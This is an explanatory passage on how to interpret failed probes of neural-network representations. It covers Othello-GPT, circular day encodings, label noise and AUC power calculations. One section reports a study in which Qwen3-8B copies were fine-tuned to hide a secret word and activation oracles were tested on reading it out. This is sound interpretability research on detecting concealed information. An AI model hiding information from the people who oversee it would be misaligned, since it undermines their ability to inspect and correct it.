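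To estimate a ceiling for the probe's score, the engineers can fine-tune a copy of the encoder (train it further) on the sharpness labels, leaving the original frozen, and score the copy on the same test items. If the copy reaches 90%, the images and labels contain enough information to do much better than the probe's 78%. If the copy also scores 78%, the engineers have no reason to attribute the errors to the encoder, and the problem may lie in the images, the labels or the number of examples.

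Agreement between human labellers gives another estimate of the ceiling. If two careful people disagree about one item in ten, a probe scored against either person's labels is unlikely to get far above 90%. But human performance is not always a good ceiling. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each of their 18 classes and asked them to classify new images. The majority answer matched the true class 63% of the time, largely because people struggled to tell clean edges from fuzzy ones. The networks reached about 98%, although the comparison was uneven because they had 1,000 training images per class. With 63% as the ceiling and random guessing (5.6%) as the floor, the networks' rescaled score would be about 1.6, but a share of what is attainable cannot exceed 1.

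*FactoryBench* contains a case of each kind. A robotics expert, who could use any tools except language models, scored 0.96 on questions about the state of a machine and 0.98 on questions about the effects of an event. The best language model scored 0.71 and 0.66 on the same questions, so the recordings contained information that the models failed to use. On questions about what would have happened in different circumstances, the expert scored 0.63 and did not beat the best model.

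### Weak probes and strong probes

A linear probe can do very little computation, so when it succeeds, the encoder has probably put the concept in an accessible form. A large neural network might compute the concept from fine detail that the encoder passed along, so its success shows that the information is there but is weaker evidence that the encoder made it accessible. However, a well-trained neural network misses less than a linear probe does, so its failure is better evidence that the concept is absent.

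Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the engineers want to know whether the encoder has computed sharpness in some form or has only preserved detail from which another network might compute it. The middle columns give the chance that each probe succeeds in either case:

| Probe | Sharpness computed | Only detail preserved | Success favours "computed" by | Failure favours "not computed" by |
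|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Neural network | 90% | 40% | 2.25 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

For the linear probe, the ratio is 60/5 for success and 95/40 for failure, so a success is much more informative than a failure. For the neural network, the ratios are 90/40 and 60/10, so failure is the more informative result.

Running both a linear probe and a neural network helps the engineers interpret the results. If the linear probe fails and the neural network succeeds, they can run the same network on vectors from an untrained encoder. A similar score suggests that the network's success comes mostly from its own training rather than from what the encoder learned. If the linear probe succeeds and the neural network fails, the engineers have probably fitted the network badly or on too little data. If both fail, the evidence that the concept is absent is limited by the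 neural network's ability to detect a concept of this kind from the available examples.

In the driving study, linear probes on averaged vectors did poorly throughout all six models at telling which way a pedestrian was walking. Theodoridis and colleagues use "absent" to mean "not linearly encoded" and leave nonlinear probes to future work. Their results rule out a good linear reading of the vectors they tested, but a nonlinear probe is still needed to test whether walking direction is encoded nonlinearly.

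### Asking the model instead

A vision-language model can answer questions, so it might seem easier to ask whether an item is sharp than to fit a probe. However, a model can give wrong answers about a concept that its representation carries. Theodoridis and colleagues tested this by fitting linear probes to the final-layer vector of the last token, from which the model chooses its answer. These are some of their results at 5 metres, as percentages of correct answers:

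| Question | Model | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which blinker is on? | Ovis2.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Which blinker is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50.0 | 99.9 |
| How many barrels are ahead? | InternVL3.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | VST-RL | 38.0 | 87.0 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Ovis2.5 | 50.0 | 64.9 |

InternVL3.5's answers about the blinkers were no better than guesses, even though a probe that took a weighted sum of its final activations gave the answer almost perfectly. The researchers call this a cognitive failure. When the probe also does badly, they call it a perceptual failure, and only that kind suggests that the concept may be missing.

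They also argue that information not linearly encoded in the final layer cannot affect the answer, because only a linear step follows. This is slightly too strong, since the model then outputs the token with the highest score. In the earlier example, an item is sharp when the activations a and b have the same sign. If the scores for "yes", "Yes", "no" and "No" were a + b, −a − b, a − b and b − a, the highest score would always belong to a correct answer, even though no single weighted sum of a and b shows whether the item is sharp. So even at the final layer, a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

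*FactoryBench* also tested Qwen3-4B by asking it questions about the items used to test the probes. When asked whether a recording showed a fault, the model said yes every time and was right in 37% of cases, while the probe was right in 83%. To identify the type of fault, the model could reason before choosing from six lettered options, and it scored 13%, slightly below random guessing. In an earlier version with the options in a fixed order, its answers had seemed to concentrate on two fault types, but shuffling the letters for each item removed this pattern.

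The comparison is not entirely fair because the probe learns from labelled examples and the model gets none. It still shows why engineers should not treat a model's wrong answers as evidence that a concept is absent. Engineers who relied on the model's replies about faults would have concluded that a concept was missing when a linear probe could decode it fairly well.

### Testing many concepts at once

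Engineers who do not yet know which concept they need may want to test hundreds. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues counted how many of 1,197 concepts various image encoders represented in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023). Many of the encoders were versions of CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions. The concepts came from Broden, a collection of 63,305 labelled images, and included scenes, objects, parts, textures, colours and materials.

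The researchers examined a fixed set of directions in the representation, taken from the weights of the classifier on top of the encoder, instead of fitting a probe to each concept. For each concept, they took equal numbers of images with and without it and ranked them by how far their vectors pointed along each direction. They calculated the average precision of each ranking, which measures how consistently the images with the concept come first. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random ranking of two equal groups. They counted a concept as encoded if at least one direction reached 0.9.

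CLIP encoders generally carried more concepts by this measure than networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. OpenAI's original CLIP encoders each carried between 77 and 105 concepts that were missing from both a version fine-tuned on ImageNet and an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. CoCa, another family of models trained on images and text, showed a similar loss, with one encoder carrying 674 concepts before fine-tuning and 530 afterwards. If the engineers fine-tune the robot's encoder, they should repeat their concept tests on the new version.

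Crabbé and colleagues suggest that the type and diversity of the training text also influence how many concepts an encoder carries. They compared CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures with different captions. Models trained with titles, or with titles and descriptions, carried relatively many concepts. Adding tags to the captions reduced the number to barely more than an ordinary classifier had.

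The counts are better for comparing encoders than for deciding whether a particular concept is missing. A fitted linear probe can combine directions, so it may find a concept that no single direction separates well. The directions also change when fine-tuning changes the classifier, which could account for part of the drop from 674 to 530. A concept can also pass by chance. With only five images in each group, a random ranking would put all five positives first once in 252 tries, and each concept may be tested against several hundred directions. The researchers report that their conclusions hold at thresholds from 0.8 to 0.95, which supports the comparison between encoders but not the verdict on each concept. The first CoCa encoder seemed to lack 523 concepts, and someone would need to fit a probe for each one before calling it absent.

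## What besides absence can make a probe fail?

A well-fitted probe can miss a concept that the representation carries. The labels may be wrong or may describe the concept differently from how the network stores it, or the probe may read the wrong vector. Engineers can check for each of these problems, usually with much less work than retraining the encoder. A probe can also miss the concept because it has too few labelled examples, but working out how many are enough takes separate calculations.

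### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from the moves so far. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, only 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, so the network had not simply memorised games.

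Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represented the board by fitting probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, barely better than on an untrained network, but probes that were small neural networks did well. The researchers concluded that if Othello-GPT represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly. The ranges below are error rates across layers. The last row also includes the vectors before the first layer, where the error was highest.

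| Probe | Labels | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 20.4–23.1% | 26.7–28.9% |
| Neural network (Li and colleagues) | black, white, empty | 1.7–11.3% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | mine, yours, empty | 0.4–9.1% | not compared here |

The two descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m × t is +1, just as an item in the invented encoder was sharp when a × b was +1. Over many games, black discs are "mine" about as often as they are "yours", so black and white discs have nearly the same average position along the "mine" direction, and a weighted sum cannot separate them.

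This also roughly accounts for the size of the error. About 53% of the squares were empty, and a linear probe can learn to recognise those. If it chose the colour of the other 47% at random, it would be wrong on about 23.5% of all squares, slightly more than the linear probes' actual error rate.

A probe can succeed with a description that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the activations. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to make a disc change sides, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.72 to 0.10, so the network uses this description of the board to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports similar linear representations in smaller Othello networks.

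The linear probes of Li and colleagues correctly showed that black and white are not linearly readable across a whole game. But someone who ran only those probes could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the network did not represent the position.

Researchers can check for this kind of mismatch by fitting a separate linear probe in each context that might matter. On black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe for black should succeed. The robot's engineers might face a similar problem if they wanted to know which way a blade points. With cameras on both sides of the belt, an encoder could represent "points left in the image" while the engineers labelled "points towards the end of the belt". A single probe would fail on the mixed images, but a separate probe for each camera would work. The engineers would only have to suspect that the camera mattered, without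 guessing how the encoder represents direction.

### Days on a circle

Some concepts need more than one number. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. To read the day in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they fitted a linear probe with two outputs, whose targets were

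cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7)

where d numbers the days from 0 to 6. Together the outputs give an angle, and the angle gives the day. The researchers call such a feature linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of the representation, but not one-dimensional.

A linear probe with one output can perform poorly even when the representation contains the concept. Suppose a representation consisted only of a circle with the seven days of the week spaced evenly around it, and someone fitted a weighted sum to predict the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The position on the circle identifies the day exactly, but the best fit would account for only 66% of the variance. It would predict 2 for Monday and 4 for Sunday, because the two days are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale.

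A linear probe can fail completely on a yes-or-no concept that is present in the representation. If the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle, the first months of the quarters (January, April, July and October) form a square. Their average is therefore the centre of the circle, which is also the average of the other eight months. Because the two averages are equal, a theorem by Belrose and colleagues implies that no linear probe fitted with cross-entropy can distinguish the two groups better than a constant guess. A linear probe for "December, January or February" would work perfectly on the same circle, because a straight line can separate those three neighbouring months from the rest.

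Real representations have many other dimensions, some of which may separate the months in a way a linear probe can use. Still, when a probe for a derived concept fails, it makes sense to fit one for the underlying variable, here the month. If the month is readable, a lookup table can supply the quarter. A small neural network could also learn the rule directly, though a curved code may require more examples.

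Poor answers are also weak evidence that a model lacks a concept. GPT-2 represents the days of the week on a circle, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31, and changing the day's position on the circle in early layers affected its answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. However, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B adds months and weekdays with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for numbers, then converts the sum back to a circular form in late layers. A network can therefore represent a concept in one form but compute with another.

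The surrounding text can also hide the circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and projected the final vectors onto the plane of the circle. Vectors for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so anyone reading the day from that plane would often have confused neighbouring days.

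Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each vector. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and the days formed seven distinct clusters. The original plot would have made the network seem to separate the days poorly, mainly because the vectors lacked a common reference point.

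### The wrong layer, token or average

Probes also fail when researchers look for a concept in a part of the network that does not hold it. Nanda and colleagues found that in the first layer of Othello-GPT, a linear probe identified empty squares with 76.8% accuracy just before the attention step and 98.9% just after it. Each token stands for one move, so its vector contains no information about earlier moves until attention copies it from their tokens.

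Token position matters for the same reason. A decoder-only model reads left to right, so in "Two days from Monday is", the vectors for "Two", "days" and "from" cannot contain the day at any layer. The vector for the final token, "is", can contain it only after the model has copied it there, which happened at layers 15 to 17 in the models that Engels and colleagues studied. A probe on "is" at layer 10 would probably miss the day, although the vector for "Monday" encoded it clearly.

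A probe confined to a few directions may miss a concept that the vector encodes in others. Engels and colleagues had noticed that phrases such as "very early on Monday" slightly shift a day's position around the circle that represents the days of the week, which suggested that the circle might also encode the time of day. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 22 clock times. The times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved a day about as much as the times did. The model did represent the time clearly, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move along the direction separating late from early changed it by one to two hours.

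Fitting a probe at every layer and position usually takes little compute, since the encoder has to process each input only once. Researchers should still confirm the best result on fresh examples.

Pooling can weaken a signal until a probe can barely detect it. Averaging can cancel a concept completely, as in the blinker example, but dilution is probably more common. Suppose an image has 100 patches and a blade appears in only one. In that patch, an activation averages 3 for sharp items and 0 for blunt ones, with a standard deviation of 1. In the other 99 patches, it averages 0 for both, with the same standard deviation.

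| What the probe reads | Gap between sharp and blunt | Standard deviation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blade's patch | 3 | 1 | 0.98 |
| The average of all patches | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

Averaging the 100 patch values divides the gap by 100 but the standard deviation by only 10. More training examples would not help, because the average has lost most of the signal. If the engineers do not know which patch shows the blade, they can use the highest value, which gives an AUC of about 0.80 in this example.

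Neuroscientists encountered the same problem in brain scans. Functional MRI measures activity in small blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons, and researchers fit classifiers to the pattern across blocks, much as machine learning researchers fit probes to activations. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, showed macaques the faces of five men and compared such classifiers with recordings from individual neurons in the same face-processing areas. They could readily decode from the scans which way a face was turned, but not whose face it was, although the neurons carried information about both. Their explanation, quoted in the science magazine Discover, is that decoding depends heavily on how the brain arranges a variable in space.

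The arrangement of neurons affects what their average activity can reveal. If all four neurons in a block fire at 10 for a left-facing head and 2 for a right-facing one, the block's average changes from 10 to 2. But if two of them fire at 10 for one man and 2 for another, and the other two do the reverse, the average is 6 for both men. Researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation, so they don't need to average.

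### Neurons that fire when something is missing

A network can represent a concept by responding to its absence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, and positive input to keep it active when the concept is absent. In the simplest case, the positive input comes from a second concept, so the neuron responds to, for example, "shiny and not sharp".

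They looked for this behaviour in image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each channel (a group of units that apply the same filter across the image) in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one. It fell to 0.03 with patches chosen because they activated the channel least. The channels often seemed to help distinguish similar classes. One that mattered for recognising Border Collies was activated by features of that breed and suppressed by features of another, the Leonberger.

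Many methods for interpreting neurons collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for what they have in common. For a neuron that fires for blunt items, these inputs are a mix of spoons, socks and marbles, and nothing about them suggests sharpness. A numerical search can also miss this neuron. If the neuron ranks every sharp image last, its average precision for "sharp" is about 0.31 on a large balanced set, compared with 0.5 for a random order. A search that keeps only high scores would therefore discard the neuron, even though it separates the two groups perfectly. Hesse and colleagues recommend also looking at the inputs that activate a neuron least.

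A linear probe has no trouble with this reversal, because its weights can be negative. If an activation is 1 for blunt items and 0 for sharp ones, a weight of −1 and a constant of 1 recover sharpness exactly. Difficulties arise when the network mixes the absent concept with another and ReLU then sets the negative values to zero. Suppose a neuron computes shininess minus sharpness, with each equal to 0 or 1:

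| Item | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny and sharp | 0 | 0 |
| Shiny and blunt | 1 | 1 |
| Dull and sharp | −1 | 0 |
| Dull and blunt | 0 | 0 |

If another activation carries shininess, a linear probe can recover sharpness for every item by subtracting the pre-ReLU value from that activation. After ReLU, dull items have the same values whether or not they are sharp, so no probe restricted to these two activations can separate them. The engineers should therefore probe the values on both sides of the ReLU before concluding that the network never computed the concept.

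### A reader with blind spots

A system could build its list by asking an activation oracle what a vector contains. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This avoids fitting a new probe for each concept, but the oracle can omit some of what the vector contains because of how it was trained.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested this with secret words. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, called subjects, to play a guessing game without saying their secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Each word had four subjects. Two gave hints and two refused to reveal anything, and within each pair one was trained only on the game and the other also on ordinary conversations. They trained an oracle on each subject's activations and a base oracle on the original model's. They then gave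 the oracles activations from the subjects and asked for the secret word.

One might expect an oracle to do best on the subject it was trained on. In fact it did worst. These are the results for the hint-giving subjects that learned only from the game:

| Oracle's training subject | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Subject with a different word | 71% | 86% |
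| Subject with the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on the refusing subjects, and the differences there were smaller. Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the word it was trained on. On subjects trained with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

The oracles still contained information about the word. When the subjects were giving hints, linear probes on a late layer of the oracles identified which of the five words was present about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The probes did about as well on the fine-tuned oracles as on the base oracle. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the probability that the oracle assigned to the correct word, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the oracle turned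 the concept into an answer.

Bersia and Gaintseva caution that the cross-validation for their probes of the subjects did not keep all the examples from one fine-tuned model in the same fold. Each probe was therefore tested on models that were also in its training data, and it could have identified the four "leaf" models by quirks unrelated to leaves. This is a serious possibility because the probes were more than 98% accurate under every condition, even when the subjects were answering arithmetic questions. The probes inside the oracles used the same kind of split, so the same doubt applies to them.

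The base oracle provides better evidence that the subjects carried the words, because it named the exact word 94% of the time without having been trained on any of the fine-tuned models. The researchers also report that probes fitted under one set of training and prompting conditions often worked under others. If an oracle leaves "sharp" off the robot's list, the engineers should give the same activations to a linear probe and to an oracle with different training. If either detects sharpness, they can replace the original oracle and keep the encoder.

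### Wrong labels and uninformative inputs

Label errors limit the score of even a perfect probe. Suppose a fraction e of the test labels are wrong, and a probe gives the true answer a fraction a of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probe agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With one label in ten wrong, a perfect probe scores 90%. With one in five wrong, a probe that is really 90% accurate scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The engineers can reverse the calculation if they know the error rate:

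a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

Researchers can estimate the labeling error rate, e, by having two people label the same items. If each person makes independent errors at rate e, the two disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the items, so 18% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 10% of the time.

Wrong labels distort a probe's score much more when the concept is rare. If 20 of 1,000 items are sharp and the rest are blunt, and 5% of the labels are wrong, then on average 19 sharp items and 49 blunt ones will be labelled "sharp". A perfect probe would detect only 19 of those 68 items, or 28%, and the engineers could easily conclude that the encoder had missed the concept.

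The formula doesn't apply when the labelling mistakes have a pattern. People labelling from photographs may consistently overlook clear glass, so a probe that correctly detects the shard is marked wrong. The engineers can find such mistakes by examining the actual objects for which the probe most confidently disagrees with the labels. If the probe is right about many of them, the engineers need to correct the labels before blaming the encoder.

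A probe can fail even with correct labels if the input contains too little information about the concept. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows how this can look like a fault in the representation. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, using only the spread of their results. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight, then switched to data in which random sampling error hid most of the variation in the true effect.

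The probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the network's prediction error rose at least twelvefold. Because the data came from a known random process, Garg could calculate the best score any method could achieve from the inputs. This ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The floor, a score based only on the studies' reported sampling errors, rose from 0.01 to 0.09. On a scale from the floor (0) to the ceiling (1), the probe went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the representation kept about the same share of the available information.

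If the robot's sharpness probe gets worse after a month of use, the engineers can repeat their earlier check by asking people to label the new images. If people also label them less accurately than before, the engineers should clean the camera lens before they retrain anything.

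## How much data does a failed probe need to count as evidence?

A probe's score on a limited number of test examples depends partly on luck. A probe might reach an AUC of 0.56 on one batch of images even if the robot's encoder carried no information about sharpness, or only 0.50 on an unlucky batch even if it carried a fair amount. To allow for this, the engineers can treat the probe as a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that its scores are unrelated to the labels. The probe succeeds if its AUC is too high to be plausibly due to chance, and otherwise it fails. Statistical power is the chance that it succeeds when the representation carries the concept at a stated strength. When power is low, the probe will often fail whether or not the concept is there.

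### The smallest AUC a test can detect

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that AUC is the same quantity as the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic. That older statistic compares every positive example with every negative one and counts how often the positive ranks higher. Statisticians had therefore already worked out how much AUC varies by chance. If a fixed probe scores n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, and the scores have nothing to do with the labels, the standard deviation of the measured AUC is

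σ₀ = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)]

With one positive and one negative, for example, the AUC is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The formula also gives √(3/12) = 0.5.

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe has to score above 0.5 + 1.645σ₀. The test is one-sided because only a high AUC counts as finding the concept. A concept whose true AUC lay exactly at that threshold would pass only half the time. For 80% power, a common convention, the true AUC must be higher by another 0.842σ₀, which gives

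smallest detectable AUC ≈ 0.5 + 2.49σ₀

| Positives | Negatives | σ₀ | AUC needed to pass | Smallest detectable AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.092 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

These figures are approximate because they use σ₀ even when the true AUC is above 0.5. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error for any true AUC, written here as A:

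SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ · n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outrank a random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that a random positive outranks two random negatives. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, all three examples are equally likely to rank lowest, and likewise highest, so both chances are 1/3 and the formula reduces to σ₀². For 50 positives and 50 negatives with a true AUC of 0.64 and exponentially distributed scores, the standard error is about 0.055 instead of 0.058. The power is then about 81%, so the approximation makes little difference here.

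The last row of the table shows why rare concepts are difficult to test. With 10 positives, σ₀ cannot fall below √(1/120), or 0.091, however many negatives the engineers add. Going from 90 negatives to 990 lowers the smallest detectable AUC only from 0.74 to 0.73. To detect an AUC of 0.55, they would need about 206 positives with unlimited negatives, or about 412 positives with as many negatives. AUC does not depend on how common the concept is, so they can collect sharp items deliberately instead of waiting for them to come down the belt. They will need separate sharp items to fit the probe, because the table counts only test examples.

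The formula for σ₀ assumes that positives and negatives have identical score distributions, which is a stronger condition than a true AUC of 0.5, as Grendár (2025) points out in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*. Grendár simulated two groups of 1,000 values centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 3. The AUC averaged 0.5, but its standard deviation was 0.0155, whereas the formula gives 0.0129. A test using the formula would raise false alarms nearly 9% of the time instead of 5%. To avoid this, Grendár estimates the variance from the ranks of the actual scores.

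The same simulation shows how a probe can miss a concept that is present. Almost every value far from zero belongs to the second group, so the groups are easy to tell apart, but the AUC is at chance. Before accepting a failed probe as evidence of absence, the engineers should plot the scores of the sharp and blunt items to see whether their spreads differ.

### When only some examples show the concept

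An image of a knife may be labelled "sharp" even though the blade is turned away from the camera and the image contains little evidence of sharpness. A test set full of such images will give a low AUC even if the encoder represents visible blades very well. In the preprint *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) analyse this problem for probes for gender, race, religion and age in language models. An auditor who gets a low AUC needs to know whether the model carries little information about gender or the test was too weak to find it.

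In their model, a fraction α (the purity) of the examples carries evidence of the concept. The representations of these examples form two Gaussian clusters, one for each label, with the same covariance. The cluster centres are a Mahalanobis distance s apart, which is the distance in standard deviations after allowing for correlations between activations. The other examples, called neutral, are unrelated to the label. Their representations come from a third Gaussian with the same covariance, centred halfway between the first two.

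To find the best possible AUC, take a random positive and a random negative. With probability α², both carry evidence, and the best probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one of them does. The gap between their centres is then half as large, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)). If neither carries evidence, the ranking is a coin toss. Adding the three cases gives

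AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

| Share of examples with evidence | Best AUC, s = 2 | Test examples needed, s = 2 | Best AUC, very large s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.92 | about 12 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.65 | about 95 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.55 | about 800 | 0.60 |

The third column assumes equal numbers of positives and negatives, 5% false alarms and 80% power. The normal approximation is rough for a sample as small as 12. In the bottom right cell, the encoder separates the concept perfectly whenever an example shows it, but the overall AUC is only 0.60. Hai and Li prove that, in this model, no nonlinear probe can do better than the best linear one, because the neutral examples contain no signal that a more powerful probe could use.

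The AUC always rises with α, so for any test set there is a smallest purity at which an ideal probe can detect the concept. When s is small, this threshold is approximately

α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

where n is the total number of test examples, z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. With s = 2 and 1,000 test examples, the formula gives about 8%, and solving the full equation gives about 9%. Halving the detectable purity takes four times as many examples. Once s is above about 6, further separation hardly lowers the threshold, because the neutral examples become the main obstacle.

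A real probe has to learn its direction from limited data, so it needs more examples. On simulated data, fitted probes began to succeed at about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical purity threshold. That threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so making up the difference with a larger sample would take roughly four to six times as many examples. The figures in the table are therefore minimums.

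### The limit that curvature sets

Hai and Li also examine what happens when representations lie on a curved surface, as the days of the week do when they form a circle. A linear probe measures distance in a straight line, like a tunnel through the earth, while the distance along the surface may be much longer. On a sphere of curvature κ, whose radius is 1/√κ, two points a distance r apart along the surface are separated by a straight line of length

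(2/√κ) · sin(√κ · r/2)

On a sphere of curvature κ, the straight-line distance between two class centers can't exceed the diameter, 2/√κ. If σ_w is the spread within each class along the line between the centers, the AUC of a linear probe is at most about Φ(√2/(√κ · σ_w)). With a radius of 1 and a spread of 1, the limit is 0.92, however far apart the classes are along the surface. Halving the radius lowers the limit to 0.76.

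More data cannot raise this limit. A nonlinear probe might get past it, but it did not in Hai and Li's simulations. They added noise in every direction, and in one case even a method that knew the true sphere and measured distances along its surface scored 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe. The noise had blurred the positions on the sphere too much for the extra distance along the surface to help. The formula assumes a sphere and a small spread along its surface, and Hai and Li show that the straight-line bound fails for some other curved surfaces. They use the result only as a qualitative guide for language models because their curvature estimates for those models are imprecise.

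### Six models and four attributes

Hai and Li tested their AUC formula on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. For each attribute they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a word or phrase such as "man" or "woman", and 680 neutral sentences with "person" or "individual". They averaged the token vectors at the middle layer and fitted logistic regression probes, keeping sentences with the same context together in cross-validation. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, all 24 combinations of model and attribute gave an AUC of 1.000. With 300 sentences, 30% of which mentioned it, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, while the formula predicted about 0.755 in every case. An auditor who saw only the lower scores might easily have concluded that the models encoded these attributes weakly.

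They then varied the purity, measuring s once for each combination and not fitting any parameters to the resulting curves. The median prediction error was 0.015, and the largest, for gender in BERT, was 0.048. This is good evidence that neutral examples dilute the score roughly as the formula predicts, but weaker evidence about the role of s, because the measured values of s ranged from 8 to 40, and at values that large the formula depends almost entirely on α. A concept that an encoder separates only moderately well would be a harder test of the formula.

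The assumptions held less well for the neutral sentences. Their centre lay reasonably close to the midpoint for 22 of the 24 combinations, the exceptions being religion in GPT-2 Medium and Large. But a probe trained only on sentences that mentioned gender could tell neutral sentences about stereotypically male occupations from those about stereotypically female ones, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, so the neutral sentences still carried gender information. This did not affect Hai and Li's main results because they had assigned the neutral labels at random. In ordinary text the labels might follow the stereotypes, and the formula would then not apply. The robot could face the same problem, since a knife with its blade hidden may still have a recognisable handle.

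The experiments also show a drawback of strong probes, which are harder to train well on few examples. Across 72 settings, with at most 300 sentences each, linear probes detected the attribute in 69, small neural networks in 53, and a kernel method (another kind of nonlinear classifier) in 46. If the engineers have only a few hundred images, a neural network's failure to detect the concept may be weaker evidence of absence than a linear probe's failure. They need to estimate each probe's power for the amount of data they have. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) estimates power for comparing two probes by counting how often simulated results are significant, and recommends power of at least 0.8. The same approach would work for the engineers' probes.

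### "Not significant" is different from "small"

Suppose the probe scores 0.53 on 50 sharp and 50 blunt items. The engineers cannot rule out chance, but this does not show that sharpness is absent. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, explains that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect, and they might be equally unsurprising if there were one. Treating such a result as evidence of absence is a common mistake. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the conclusion was based on a non-significant test.

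No experiment can show that a true AUC is exactly 0.5, but it can show that the AUC is too small to matter. In an equivalence test, the researchers first choose the smallest effect they care about, then try to reject every effect at least that large. Lakens describes the usual version, which tests for effects in both directions. For a probe, only a high AUC would show that it had found the concept, so a single test against an upper bound is enough:

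1. Before looking at the results, choose the smallest AUC that would matter, such as 0.60.
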